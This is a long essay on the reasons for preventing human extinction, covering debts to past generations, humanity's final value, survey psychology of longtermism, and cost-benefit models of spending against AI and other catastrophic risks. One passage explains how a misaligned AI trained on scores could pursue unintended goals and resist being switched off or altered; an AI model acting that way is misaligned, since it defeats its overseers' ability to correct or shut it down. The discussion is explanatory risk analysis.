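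Suppose a woman went hungry for years to found a village school. If anyone can wrong the dead, her great-grandchildren would surely wrong her by burning it down for fun. It is less clear that they would wrong her by having no children. Several generations have already had an education because of her, and she may never have thought about the twentieth generation.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that this argument is ambiguous about what realising the benefits of a sacrifice would involve. She also objects that it assumes, without support, that people can benefit from coming into existence and that these benefits matter. If she is right, the argument can't avoid disputes about possible people, though it seemed to.

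The dead also wanted different things. Many made sacrifices for a family, a nation or a religion, and some expected the world to end soon. We don't think a crusader's death obliges us to finish the crusade. Dees accepts that traditions should bind a society together in some ways and not in others. But once we choose which sacrifices to honour, much of our reason for honouring them seems to come from the goal rather than from the people who died for it.

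Even so, someone who acts on a debt to the dead need not be an altruist. The dead cared about the welfare of later people, but she may be acting only to meet her obligation, as someone might return a book only because he promised to.

### Ord's five grounds

Ord gives five kinds of reason to prevent an existential catastrophe, and they differ in how far they depend on welfare:

| Ground | What would be bad about the catastrophe | Does it depend on welfare? |
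|---|---|---|
| Present | People alive now would suffer and die | Yes |
| Future | Humanity would lose everything it could have become | Largely, though achievements might also matter for their own sake |
| Past | We would fail the people who built our world | Indirectly, since many of them worked for the good of posterity |
| Civilizational virtue | Humanity would have shown itself imprudent, impatient and undisciplined | Not directly |
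| Cosmic significance | The universe might lose its only beings capable of understanding it or acting morally | Not necessarily |

Ord's main reason for wanting to prevent existential catastrophe is the future that would be lost. According to The New York Review of Books, he thinks our descendants may colonize galaxies and explore experiences and ways of thinking that we can't yet understand. Such a future could contain an enormous amount of welfare, but a scholar might want it for the discoveries alone.

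The appeal to virtue treats humanity as a single agent with a character. A teenager who smokes is imprudent because she is the one who will be ill at sixty. When one generation takes risks with the lives of later ones, "selfish" seems a better word than "imprudent", unless humanity really is one agent living through all the generations. Selfishness is bad mainly because of what it does to other people, so the appeal to virtue may depend on their welfare. Ord allows that talk of humanity's virtues may be just a useful way to diagnose its weaknesses.

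Humanity's cosmic significance depends on whether other civilizations like ours exist, which we don't know. If we discovered a wise and artistic civilization around a nearby star, humanity would no longer be the universe's only hope of art or justice. But we would still have just as much reason to mourn everyone who died if humanity ended, and just as large a debt to our ancestors. The appeal to cosmic significance may also be partly about welfare. Finneron-Burns quotes Ord as valuing humans partly because they are the only beings that we know of who can respond to moral reasons and push the world towards what is best, which presumably includes making other beings' lives better.

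### When people's lives are not good

Finneron-Burns describes a future she calls Hell on Earth, in which every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. If humanity is valuable in itself, we might seem to have a reason to keep it going even then. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and he thinks that if people's lives weren't worth living, this would presumably outweigh or cancel our reason to preserve humanity. Scheffler attaches a similar condition to his view, as do Kaczmarek and Beard to theirs.

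Fanciullo calls these "additional value views", because they add something to the value of future people's welfare. He thinks it is hard to say how much they add. To illustrate his argument with invented figures, suppose the future will contain 1,000 lives. Each is either barely worth living, at +1, or barely not worth living, at −1. Suppose also that humanity's survival is worth another 100 units:

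| Lives at +1 | Lives at −1 | Total welfare | Survival compared with extinction, counting only welfare | Survival compared with extinction, adding 100 for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Better | Better |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | Equally good | Better |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | Worse | Better |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | Worse | Equally good |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Worse | Worse |

Fanciullo would ask why the figure is 100 and not 10 or 500. A defender could avoid choosing a figure by saying that humanity's value never makes up for a negative total. But then survival is no better than extinction when the total is −2. Fanciullo thinks this would make humanity's value no greater than the difference between a life barely worth living and one just short of worth living.

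Another defence is that humanity's value and people's welfare are too different to compare exactly. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have changed that. Similarly, when total welfare is slightly negative, survival might be neither better nor worse than extinction, even if welfare changed slightly. Fanciullo finds this coherent but thinks the same problem arises at a different point. If a future in which all 1,000 lives are bad is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a first point at which survival becomes definitely worse, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary.

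Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown these views to be false. The arbitrariness he objects to is also common. Governments buy paintings with money that could have paid for hospital beds. Nobody can say exactly how many beds a Vermeer is worth, but it doesn't follow that the painting is worth nothing, or at most one bed.

Frick's suggestion that bad lives might *cancel* our reason to preserve humanity points to a better defence. A family reunion that loses all its value because everyone quarrels could still have been worth a great deal if they had got on. Humanity's own value could likewise be enormous when people's lives are good and zero when they are bad. It would then rarely determine whether survival is better than extinction, but it would affect how much we should give up to prevent extinction. But a single life getting slightly worse could then wipe out an enormous value. That value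 could instead fade gradually as lives got worse, though Fanciullo could then ask why it fades at one rate and not another.

Humanity could also lose its special value while everyone remained happy. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away people's ability to reason, so that they can no longer use complex language or produce art and science. If they and their descendants were content, an altruist who cared only about how pleasant their lives were would have little to regret. But nearly everything on Frick's list would be gone, and someone who valued humanity for those capacities might think this outcome no better than extinction.

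### How long humanity should last

Unlike the reasons that came from our own projects, reasons based on final value don't fade after a few centuries. If acid rain will destroy a statue over the next thousand years, its curator already has a reason to protect it. On Frick's argument, we similarly have a reason to care about a threat that would end humanity in the year 12,000. Cohen's conservatism also has no obvious time limit, since each generation would have a reason to keep the valuable things it finds.

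Frick needs humanity's longer survival to be better, but he doesn't need its value to grow in proportion to time. A cathedral doesn't double in value by standing for a second thousand years, although it would be a pity if it fell down after the first. If humanity's value doesn't grow in proportion to time either, Frick's argument can't produce the huge figures that strong longtermists use, even for a future of millions of years.

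We also need to know what has to survive. Finneron-Burns describes Frick's imagined case in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Preserving humanity in this sense can't require people to remember everything, since we know almost nothing about individuals who lived 50,000 years ago. It seems enough for each generation to inherit something from the one before, though philosophers disagree about whether artificial minds could continue that inheritance.

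### Humanity's value and present suffering

The good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. Finneron-Burns gives the example that if climate change threatens us with extinction, preventing it might require people to give up meat, travel and washing machines, and perhaps to accept real suffering. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh that suffering.

Defenders usually reply that other considerations can outweigh humanity's value, but they say much less about when this should happen. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking his readers not to expect him to say how far we should follow his conservative principle when it conflicts with other truths.

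The aid worker needs a more definite answer if she is to decide where to give. Suppose she thinks humanity's final value is as important as a billion lives, and can support a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in ten million. On this ground alone, the project is worth:

10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100 lives

Bednets would save a hundred lives for about $400,000. If the project costs more than that, humanity's final value doesn't by itself give her a reason to prefer it to bednets. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the same project is worth a billion lives. To reach that figure from final value alone, she would have to value humanity as much as 10¹⁶ lives, which is more than a million times the number of people now alive.

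She may well refuse to measure humanity's value in lives. Most of us would save a child from a burning museum before any painting, which suggests that even things of great final value usually matter less than people. But when one painting is lost, many others remain, along with people to enjoy them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make or enjoy art. She could reasonably give humanity's survival a good deal of weight without letting it override every claim of people who are suffering now.

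### Whether altruism is still needed

Frick's reason to preserve humanity comes from the value of humanity, not from what survival would do for anyone, so it is not altruistic. His condition that people's lives be worth living is harder to separate from altruism. A gallery owner may throw out a painting once the paint has flaked off, but not for the painting's sake. If "flourishing" meant only that people still produced good science and music, Frick's condition might not depend on concern for anyone's sake either. But unhappy composers in the year 3000 could meet that condition, and the natural reason to count their misery against humanity's survival is concern for them.

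So altruism isn't Frick's reason for wanting humanity to survive, but it probably explains why he would stop wanting this if people's lives were bad enough. The scholar could consistently drop that condition and want humanity to continue even in Hell on Earth, as long as somebody there was still doing mathematics. Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard don't go that far.

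## Whether the two concerns go together in people

The aid worker and the scholar are invented, and showing that each is coherent doesn't tell us how many real people are like them. Almost everyone who cares about strangers may also care about the distant future. Or the two concerns may compete, so that people who worry about the distant future have less sympathy for victims of a famine today, as critics of longtermism often suspect. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly with surveys of people they recruit online.

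### Whether people who favour the future neglect the present

Syropoulos and colleagues ran six studies with 4,032 participants and identified longtermists with a seven-item questionnaire. Participants answered each item four times, for dates 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead, by moving a slider from 0 to 100. They counted as longtermists if they scored at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones. About a quarter qualified, but many of them are probably not longtermists in the philosophers' sense, because moving a slider requires no sacrifice.

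Participants also sorted people, animals and other things into circles of moral concern, from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle). These are the average scores in the first study, which had 693 participants:

| | Longtermists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A person 100 years from now | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| A person 1,000 years from now | 1.46 | 0.94 |
| A person 10,000 years from now | 1.33 | 0.68 |
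| A person 100,000 years from now | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| Members of other social groups today | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Animals and nature today | 1.74 | 1.51 |

Most people's concern fades quickly with distance in time, while longtermists' fades much less. Longtermists also gave higher scores than most people did to members of other groups alive today, and even they scored those groups above anyone in the future.

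Across all six studies, longtermists scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than other people on regard for the future and 0.37 higher on regard for the present. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen longtermist would show more regard for the present than a randomly chosen non-longtermist about 60 per cent of the time. In one study, the difference for the present was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

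So there is no sign here that people who favour the future care less about the present. However, participants can put everybody in the inner circle, so they don't have to choose between groups as they would if they were dividing $100 between asteroid detection and bednets. Some people also give high scores to whatever a survey asks about, which would make the two kinds of concern look more closely linked than they are.

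Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *The case for longtermism*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They found that longtermists worried more about global warming and reported doing more about it. Longtermists also showed more support for policies meant to protect future people from climate change and disadvantaged minorities today.

In an experiment with 2,135 people, some participants imagined finding broken glass on a hiking trail and considered whether it mattered if the glass would hurt someone soon or in the distant future. The exercise raised their sense of responsibility for distant generations by 0.63 standard deviations compared with a control group. Participants could give part of a possible $10 bonus to a charity that protects forests for future generations, and the exercise had a much smaller effect on these donations, 0.14 standard deviations. Three other exercises, such as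 writing a letter from the year 2500, also increased people's sense of responsibility but had no significant direct effect on donations.

Concern for the future and concern for others' welfare easily go together on climate change, since cutting emissions helps people now as well as later. In the glass example, the aim is to spare hikers an injury, and someone could pick up the glass without caring whether anyone used the trail again. These results are therefore more about how well future people live than about whether there are any.

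### Concern for one's own future

People differ in how closely connected they feel to the person they will be in ten years, and some think of that person almost as a stranger. Psychologists call this connection future self-continuity, and people who feel it more strongly tend to save more money and exercise more. If they also tend to care more about future generations, that care might come partly from concern for themselves.

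In *A Future Beyond Ourselves*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues studied this in 9,570 Americans. Across their studies, the average correlation between future self-continuity and a sense of responsibility for future generations was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 5 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). With a relationship this weak, there could still be many people like the careful egoist from the first section.

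A second trait, the habit of considering the future consequences of one's actions, correlated more strongly with responsibility, at 0.48. But one of the items used to measure it is about considering how things might be in the future and trying to influence them. An altruist could agree with that as readily as an egoist, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence of self-regard than it seems.

Syropoulos and colleagues then tested whether one kind of concern produces the other. In an experiment with 1,598 people, one group listed ways they would still be the same in 25 years, and a control group described their daily routine. The first group felt more connected to their future selves, and also more responsible for future generations, by 0.24 standard deviations. When they repeated the experiment with 2,674 people, the listing task again strengthened people's connection to their future selves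 but had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility.

In the larger experiment, another group wrote about a sacrifice they had made for future generations. Afterwards, they felt slightly more responsible for future generations and scored higher on considering the consequences for their own future. So concern for others might encourage concern for oneself, as well as the reverse. Alternatively, people who can picture the future vividly may care more about everyone in it, including themselves. The correlation is real but small, and there is little evidence that concern for future generations grows out of self-interest.

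### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a version of Parfit's two wars to test how much people care whether there are future generations at all. They asked people to rank three outcomes:

1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

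The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80 per cent dying as the next and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. They counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In deaths alone, the first difference is four times as large.

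Other groups saw altered versions. In one the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it sterilised people instead of killing them. A third version reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, including that survivors might recover and humanity could then have a long future. A fourth described a utopia that would last for a very long time unless everyone died. The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were:

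| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the wars, and these results support that prediction. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long term. The zebra version supports the first part of this explanation, since people probably feel less for zebras, and the reminder supports the second. The result for sterilisation was less clear, since it made a large difference in Britain but the difference in America was not quite statistically significant.

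The last column covers 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Most of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. But the sample is small, and the cause they had chosen depends on this judgement or something close to it.

The utopia had the largest effect on the public. It was described as a world without war, crime or depression, in which people were much happier than they are today. The description also said that humanity would recover to its original size after the smaller catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The effect therefore doesn't by itself show that people care about extinction because of the welfare of those who would otherwise live. The aid worker might have changed her answer because the future people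 would be happy, but the scholar could have changed his because of the knowledge and culture.

The promise of recovery may also have mattered. Someone who read the original version might reasonably have thought that civilization would never recover from 6.4 billion deaths. She would then think that the smaller catastrophe destroys most of what extinction would, so she could care a great deal about the long-term future and still say that the first difference was greater.

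A separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers is more informative about motives. Of the participants, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. But when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, they gave an average answer of 4.45 out of 7, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Those who agreed more strongly were slightly more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). Most people therefore seem to object to extinction without being much drawn to the impersonal view that the absence of future happy lives is a loss.

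The expected quality of the future mattered more. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. A total utilitarian would expect this, but so would Frick and Scheffler, who want humanity to continue only if people flourish.

### The reasons people give

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed Americans and Chinese people between July 2022 and March 2024. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. These majorities are a little smaller than the 78 per cent in the earlier survey, perhaps because people could now also answer "neither good nor bad", as 21 to 27 per cent did.

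The American participants rated possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The three they supported most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that we would have failed in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The first could be the scholar's reason, and the third is the aid worker's. The second is harder to classify, because a duty to protect future generations might be a duty to make their lives go well or a duty to make sure they exist. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad.

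So ordinary people seem to have several of the motives that philosophers try to separate. But they may not have thought much about these reasons before seeing them listed in a survey, and someone who supports all three may not know which she would keep if they conflicted.

Coleman and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between the three outcomes. Some of their questions mentioned advanced AI as a possible cause of extinction, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, but they didn't ask why people fear extinction from AI in particular. Someone who fears it might be thinking about her own death, her children's lives or the end of human history. None of the studies in this section shows which of these is most common.

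### What spending and saving reveal

Telling a researcher that extinction would be bad takes little effort, so some people prefer to look at behaviour. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a paper about when to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities, one commenter pointed to falling birth rates. The commenter argued that most people put their family's material well-being well ahead of having as many descendants as possible in later centuries. Another participant replied that people's concern for the future of humanity is strong, though not particularly coherent.

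Birth rates are weak evidence for the first commenter's view. A couple who stop at one child may badly want humanity to survive, but they know that a second child would make no real difference to whether it does. They can also want children to exist in the year 2500 without wanting to raise another one now.

Saving is a more common example. People often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, and many save too little for retirement even though they care what happens to them at seventy. Their neglect of more distant futures may therefore also be partly due to impatience and a lack of imagination.

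The main objection to judging people by their spending is that individuals can hardly affect whether humanity survives. Protection from extinction is also a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it. If a telescope finds an asteroid in time, people who paid nothing towards the telescope survive too. As Schubert and colleagues note, others have argued that this leads people to invest too little in such protection. Someone could therefore want the telescope very much and still reasonably decide not to put $100 towards it.

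People seem to see themselves as fairly powerless to reduce the risk of extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce it, Americans gave governments an average of 5.78 out of 7 and ordinary citizens 3.04, the lowest rating of any group. The median participant also thought the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11 per cent. But the researchers didn't ask participants to pay any of this, or to say what the world should give up to fund it.

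Asking what *society* should put first avoids the problem of individual powerlessness, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked only about extinction, 63 per cent of American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

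This low ranking would be puzzling even if people cared only about those alive today, so it doesn't show that they care little about the far future. The median American thought there was a 5 per cent chance of extinction within a century. If the danger came soon, a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people would mean 400 million expected deaths. Someone who believed this and thought we could substantially reduce the risk would be unlikely to rank it below law and order, even if she gave no weight to later generations.

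So the ranking probably doesn't reflect a careful comparison of the stakes. Two experiments by Coleman and colleagues support this. In the first, the median participant said extinction would have to be 20 per cent likely to become the top priority. Participants who had first considered a threat to a city of a million people gave a median of 9.5 per cent, but they didn't give extinction any higher priority over other issues. In the second, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This didn't change their priorities either, although most could do the practice problems.

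People's behaviour does count against the claim that most of them give every possible future life as much weight as a life today. If they did, a tiny chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives would often be enough to make them donate. They wouldn't be put off by others benefiting without paying, because their aim would be to benefit others. Few people behave like this. But most people's behaviour is compatible with Scheffler's claim that we already care a lot about humanity's survival, because an attachment to humanity needn't grow with the number of people who might live.

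### What correlations can and can't settle

The survey evidence is most useful for deciding whether the two concerns are separable in psychology. One of the studies by Syropoulos and colleagues measured several relevant attitudes in 521 people:

| Measures compared | Correlation | Share of people in the top half on one who are also in the top half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Regard for future people and regard for present people, animals and nature | 0.40 | 63% |
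| Longtermist beliefs and support for the principles of effective altruism | 0.39 | 63% |
| Longtermist beliefs and impartial concern for others' welfare | 0.33 | 61% |
| Regard for future people and impartial concern for others' welfare | 0.25 | 58% |

The last column assumes the scores follow a bell curve. It would be 50 per cent if the measures were unrelated and 100 per cent if they matched perfectly. The two concerns clearly tend to go together, but many people have much more of one than the other. In the first row, more than a third of those with above-average regard for the present have below-average regard for future people, which is roughly the aid worker's position. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because imprecise questionnaires make them look weaker.

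The scholar is harder to find in data like these because the questions are about how much moral concern people have for someone living in 10,000 years. He might have none, even though he wants that person to read novels and do mathematics. To find him, researchers would have to ask how bad it would be if future people were perfectly happy but had lost all interest in both.

Even a strong correlation would not show that one concern justifies the other. If everyone who loved opera also gave generously to charity, we wouldn't infer that the case for opera rests on the case for charity, since both habits might come from having a good income. Concern for strangers and concern for the future might likewise come from a warm temperament or a vivid imagination. Syropoulos and colleagues found that a sense of moral obligation and identification with all of humanity partly accounted for the link between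 longtermist beliefs and regard for future people. This may help explain how people come to have that regard, but it doesn't show whether they have good reason for it.

Nor would a correlation of zero show that the two concerns are separable in justification, because people often fail to see what their principles imply. Some eighteenth-century slaveholders declared that all men were created equal, a principle that counted against slavery whether or not they noticed. The aid worker's principles might likewise give her a reason to care about the year 12,000 even if she never thinks about it.

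Surveys of people's reasons are more relevant to the question of justification, but they can't settle it. Even if nine in ten people said they wanted humanity to survive for the sake of its progress, Greaves and the scholar would still disagree about whether progress matters apart from welfare.

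## Preventing AI extinction for the sake of people alive now

If an AI system killed everyone, about eight billion people now alive would die. An aid worker who distributes bed nets could object to this for her own sake and that of the families she helps, without having any view about the distant future. An egoist could object too, because he would also die. The strength of the objection depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost to prevent.

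In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. Someone might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or an AI far more capable than people might wipe us out, perhaps without any malice. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how the second could happen. Developers train AI systems by scoring what they do, but a system can earn high scores while pursuing a goal nobody intended. One model learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but it still headed right when researchers moved the coin. That mistake was harmless in a game, but a much more capable system might work out that it would achieve less of its goal if people switched it off or altered it, which would give it a reason to stop them.

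### Jones's spending rule

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, meaning they will spend that much across many small risk reductions to prevent one expected death. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this method to extinction. He points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3 per cent. He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount, but the figure suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of this size.

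In his model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, the rest of her life is worth V to her, and β discounts it because it comes later. She chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good when she spends it on safety as when she consumes it:

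u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Jones gets his rule by multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)c. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, then x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), and:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would cut a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. For the value of life he divides $10 million by an average American's annual consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180 years of consumption. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the result is:

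0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That would be about $550 billion a year for the United States. In January 2025 Jones wrote that spending at least this much was likely to be optimal, but by March he wrote only that it could be optimal.

### From the rule to a share of GDP

Effectiveness, risk and consumption all change as spending rises, so Jones also built a fuller model. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the optimal share falls to 8.3 per cent.

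He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average optimum was 8.1 per cent. In a third of the runs the optimum was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. For example, the optimum is zero for a risk of 0.1 per cent under the other baseline assumptions. These figures come from his drafts of early 2025, and Gilson reports about the same average a year later. The published abstract has a more cautious claim, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

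However, the percentages look too high for a 1 per cent risk. On Jones's figures, removing the avoidable half of that risk is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, so removing two-thirds of that half is worth about 40 per cent. Yet spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years to do so adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts the consumption that people give up over ten years as if they gave it up for only one.

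In the baseline case, correcting this has the same effect as cutting the danger to people alive now to a tenth. The table compares the two versions. The last column, and the middle column for risks of 5 and 10 per cent, are calculated here from Jones's formula.

| Whose lives count | Risk of extinction over ten years | Best share of GDP, on Jones's formula | Best share, counting all ten years of cost |
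|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| People alive now | 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| People alive now | 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| People alive now | 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| People alive now and an equal number of future people | 1% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With the correction, the first dollar spent against a 1 per cent risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so people who cared only about themselves should spend nothing. The same correction would reduce the simple rule's figure from 1.8 per cent to about 0.18 per cent.

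Jones's large percentages would still be right if the risk over the next ten years were 5 or 10 per cent. Those are the median answers in a survey he cites, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 AI researchers. But the survey didn't ask only about the next ten years, so its answers can't be used directly in the model. A lower risk could also justify the spending if it were more effective than Jones assumes.

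The last row of the table shows the optimum when future generations count a little. Jones adds as many future people as there are people now, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This nearly doubles optimal spending on his own figures, and raises it from zero to 4.9 per cent of GDP in the corrected version. So when the risk is around 1 per cent, a quite limited concern for later people can determine whether any spending is justified.

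### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley use much the same method for several catastrophes at once, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their main inputs are estimates that Ord published in 2020. He put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. From these they work out an American's own risk:

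1. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, so the risk over the century is 17 per cent.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent in the next one.
3. A catastrophe that kills five billion out of nine billion people would kill a given American with a probability of 5/9, which makes her risk about 1.03 per cent.
4. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1 per cent.

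That is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. More than half of it comes from AI, and the AI estimate is also the least certain. Shulman and Thornley mention a 2021 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of more than 10 per cent before 2070, and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers with a median of 5 per cent. The 2024 survey has medians of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If we use 5 per cent for AI instead of Ord's 10, an American's risk over the decade is about 0.7 per cent, so the argument doesn't depend on the higher figure. But all of these estimates are informed guesses that predate the most capable AI systems of 2026.

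Shulman and Thornley list things the US government could do for less than $400 billion over ten years. About $300 billion would go toward pandemic defenses, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go toward reducing the risk of nuclear war, and up to another $10 billion toward AI safety and governance. They think the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

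That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year. This reduces its value to $646 billion, or $517 billion if only Americans already alive count, and both figures are well above the cost.

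The values and discount rates are standard, and where Shulman and Thornley have a choice, they usually pick the option that weakens their case. Their estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is much less secure. They defend it by asking us to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. It might well do so, but this thought experiment reflects their belief and gives us little independent reason to share it. Their estimate also assumes that money is far more effective than Jones assumes. In Jones's baseline case, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much.

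The AI part of the package costs so little that it could pass the same test with a far smaller reduction in risk. At $10 billion, it would pass if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one chance in 65,000. Someone who thinks Shulman and Thornley are too optimistic about the package as a whole could still accept that the AI part passes.

### Whether longtermism asks too much of a democracy

Shulman and Thornley want the government to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but they don't think it should justify the spending by appealing to future generations. They say the usual longtermist argument "overshoots", because if the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive now would be worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. The government might pay researchers to give up any technology that was even slightly risky, or build underground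 colonies whose residents had to stay cut off from the rest of the world. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would soon vote it out.

Jones counted only as many future people as are alive now. If we instead count 10¹⁶ in full, Jones's formula implies that the best policy is to spend more than 95 per cent of GDP on safety every year for a decade, even if the risk is only 1 per cent.

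Ord rejects the charge. He thinks someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what the government may force anyone to give up. Most of us accept similar limits on helping foreigners. We can believe that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Manchester without concluding that the government should take nearly everything we own and send it abroad. Longtermists can also take account of moral uncertainty and of what voters will accept. Someone who wants to prevent extinction because of a debt to past generations has no reason to demand unlimited sacrifices. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested raising the world's spending on existential risks a hundredfold from less than a thousandth of a per cent of its income, and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent.

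Ord seems right that longtermists aren't committed to ruinous taxes. But a government also needs to know when to stop spending, and one of the two authors answered that Ord's alternatives give it little help. For example, we can't use a debt to our ancestors to work out how much a $1 billion project must reduce the risk to be worth the money. We can work this out with cost-benefit analysis, but only because it relies on citizens' willingness to pay for their own safety.

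Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little by accepting this standard, because the projects that do most to prevent extinction are also good ways to save lives soon. Each further project also has less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would lower the overall risk by only a quarter of a point.

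The main exception is a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. It would protect hardly anyone alive today, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges. The policy therefore leaves room for concern about the long-term future, but only to the extent that citizens have it.

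### When the risk is small

The aid worker has a stricter standard than the US government, because she can save a life for about $4,000 with bednets, while the government will spend $7 million or more to save an American. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would bring the cost down to $16,000 per life, still more than bednets. The $10 billion for AI safety would match bednets only if it lowered the risk by about 0.05 points.

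Her answer depends heavily on how far a project reduces the risk. The next table compares what she would pay if only the eight billion people alive now count with the number of lives at stake if we also count 10¹⁶ future people:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Cost of saving as many with bednets | Expected lives if 10¹⁶ future people count |
|---|---|---|---|
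| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $32 billion | 10 trillion |
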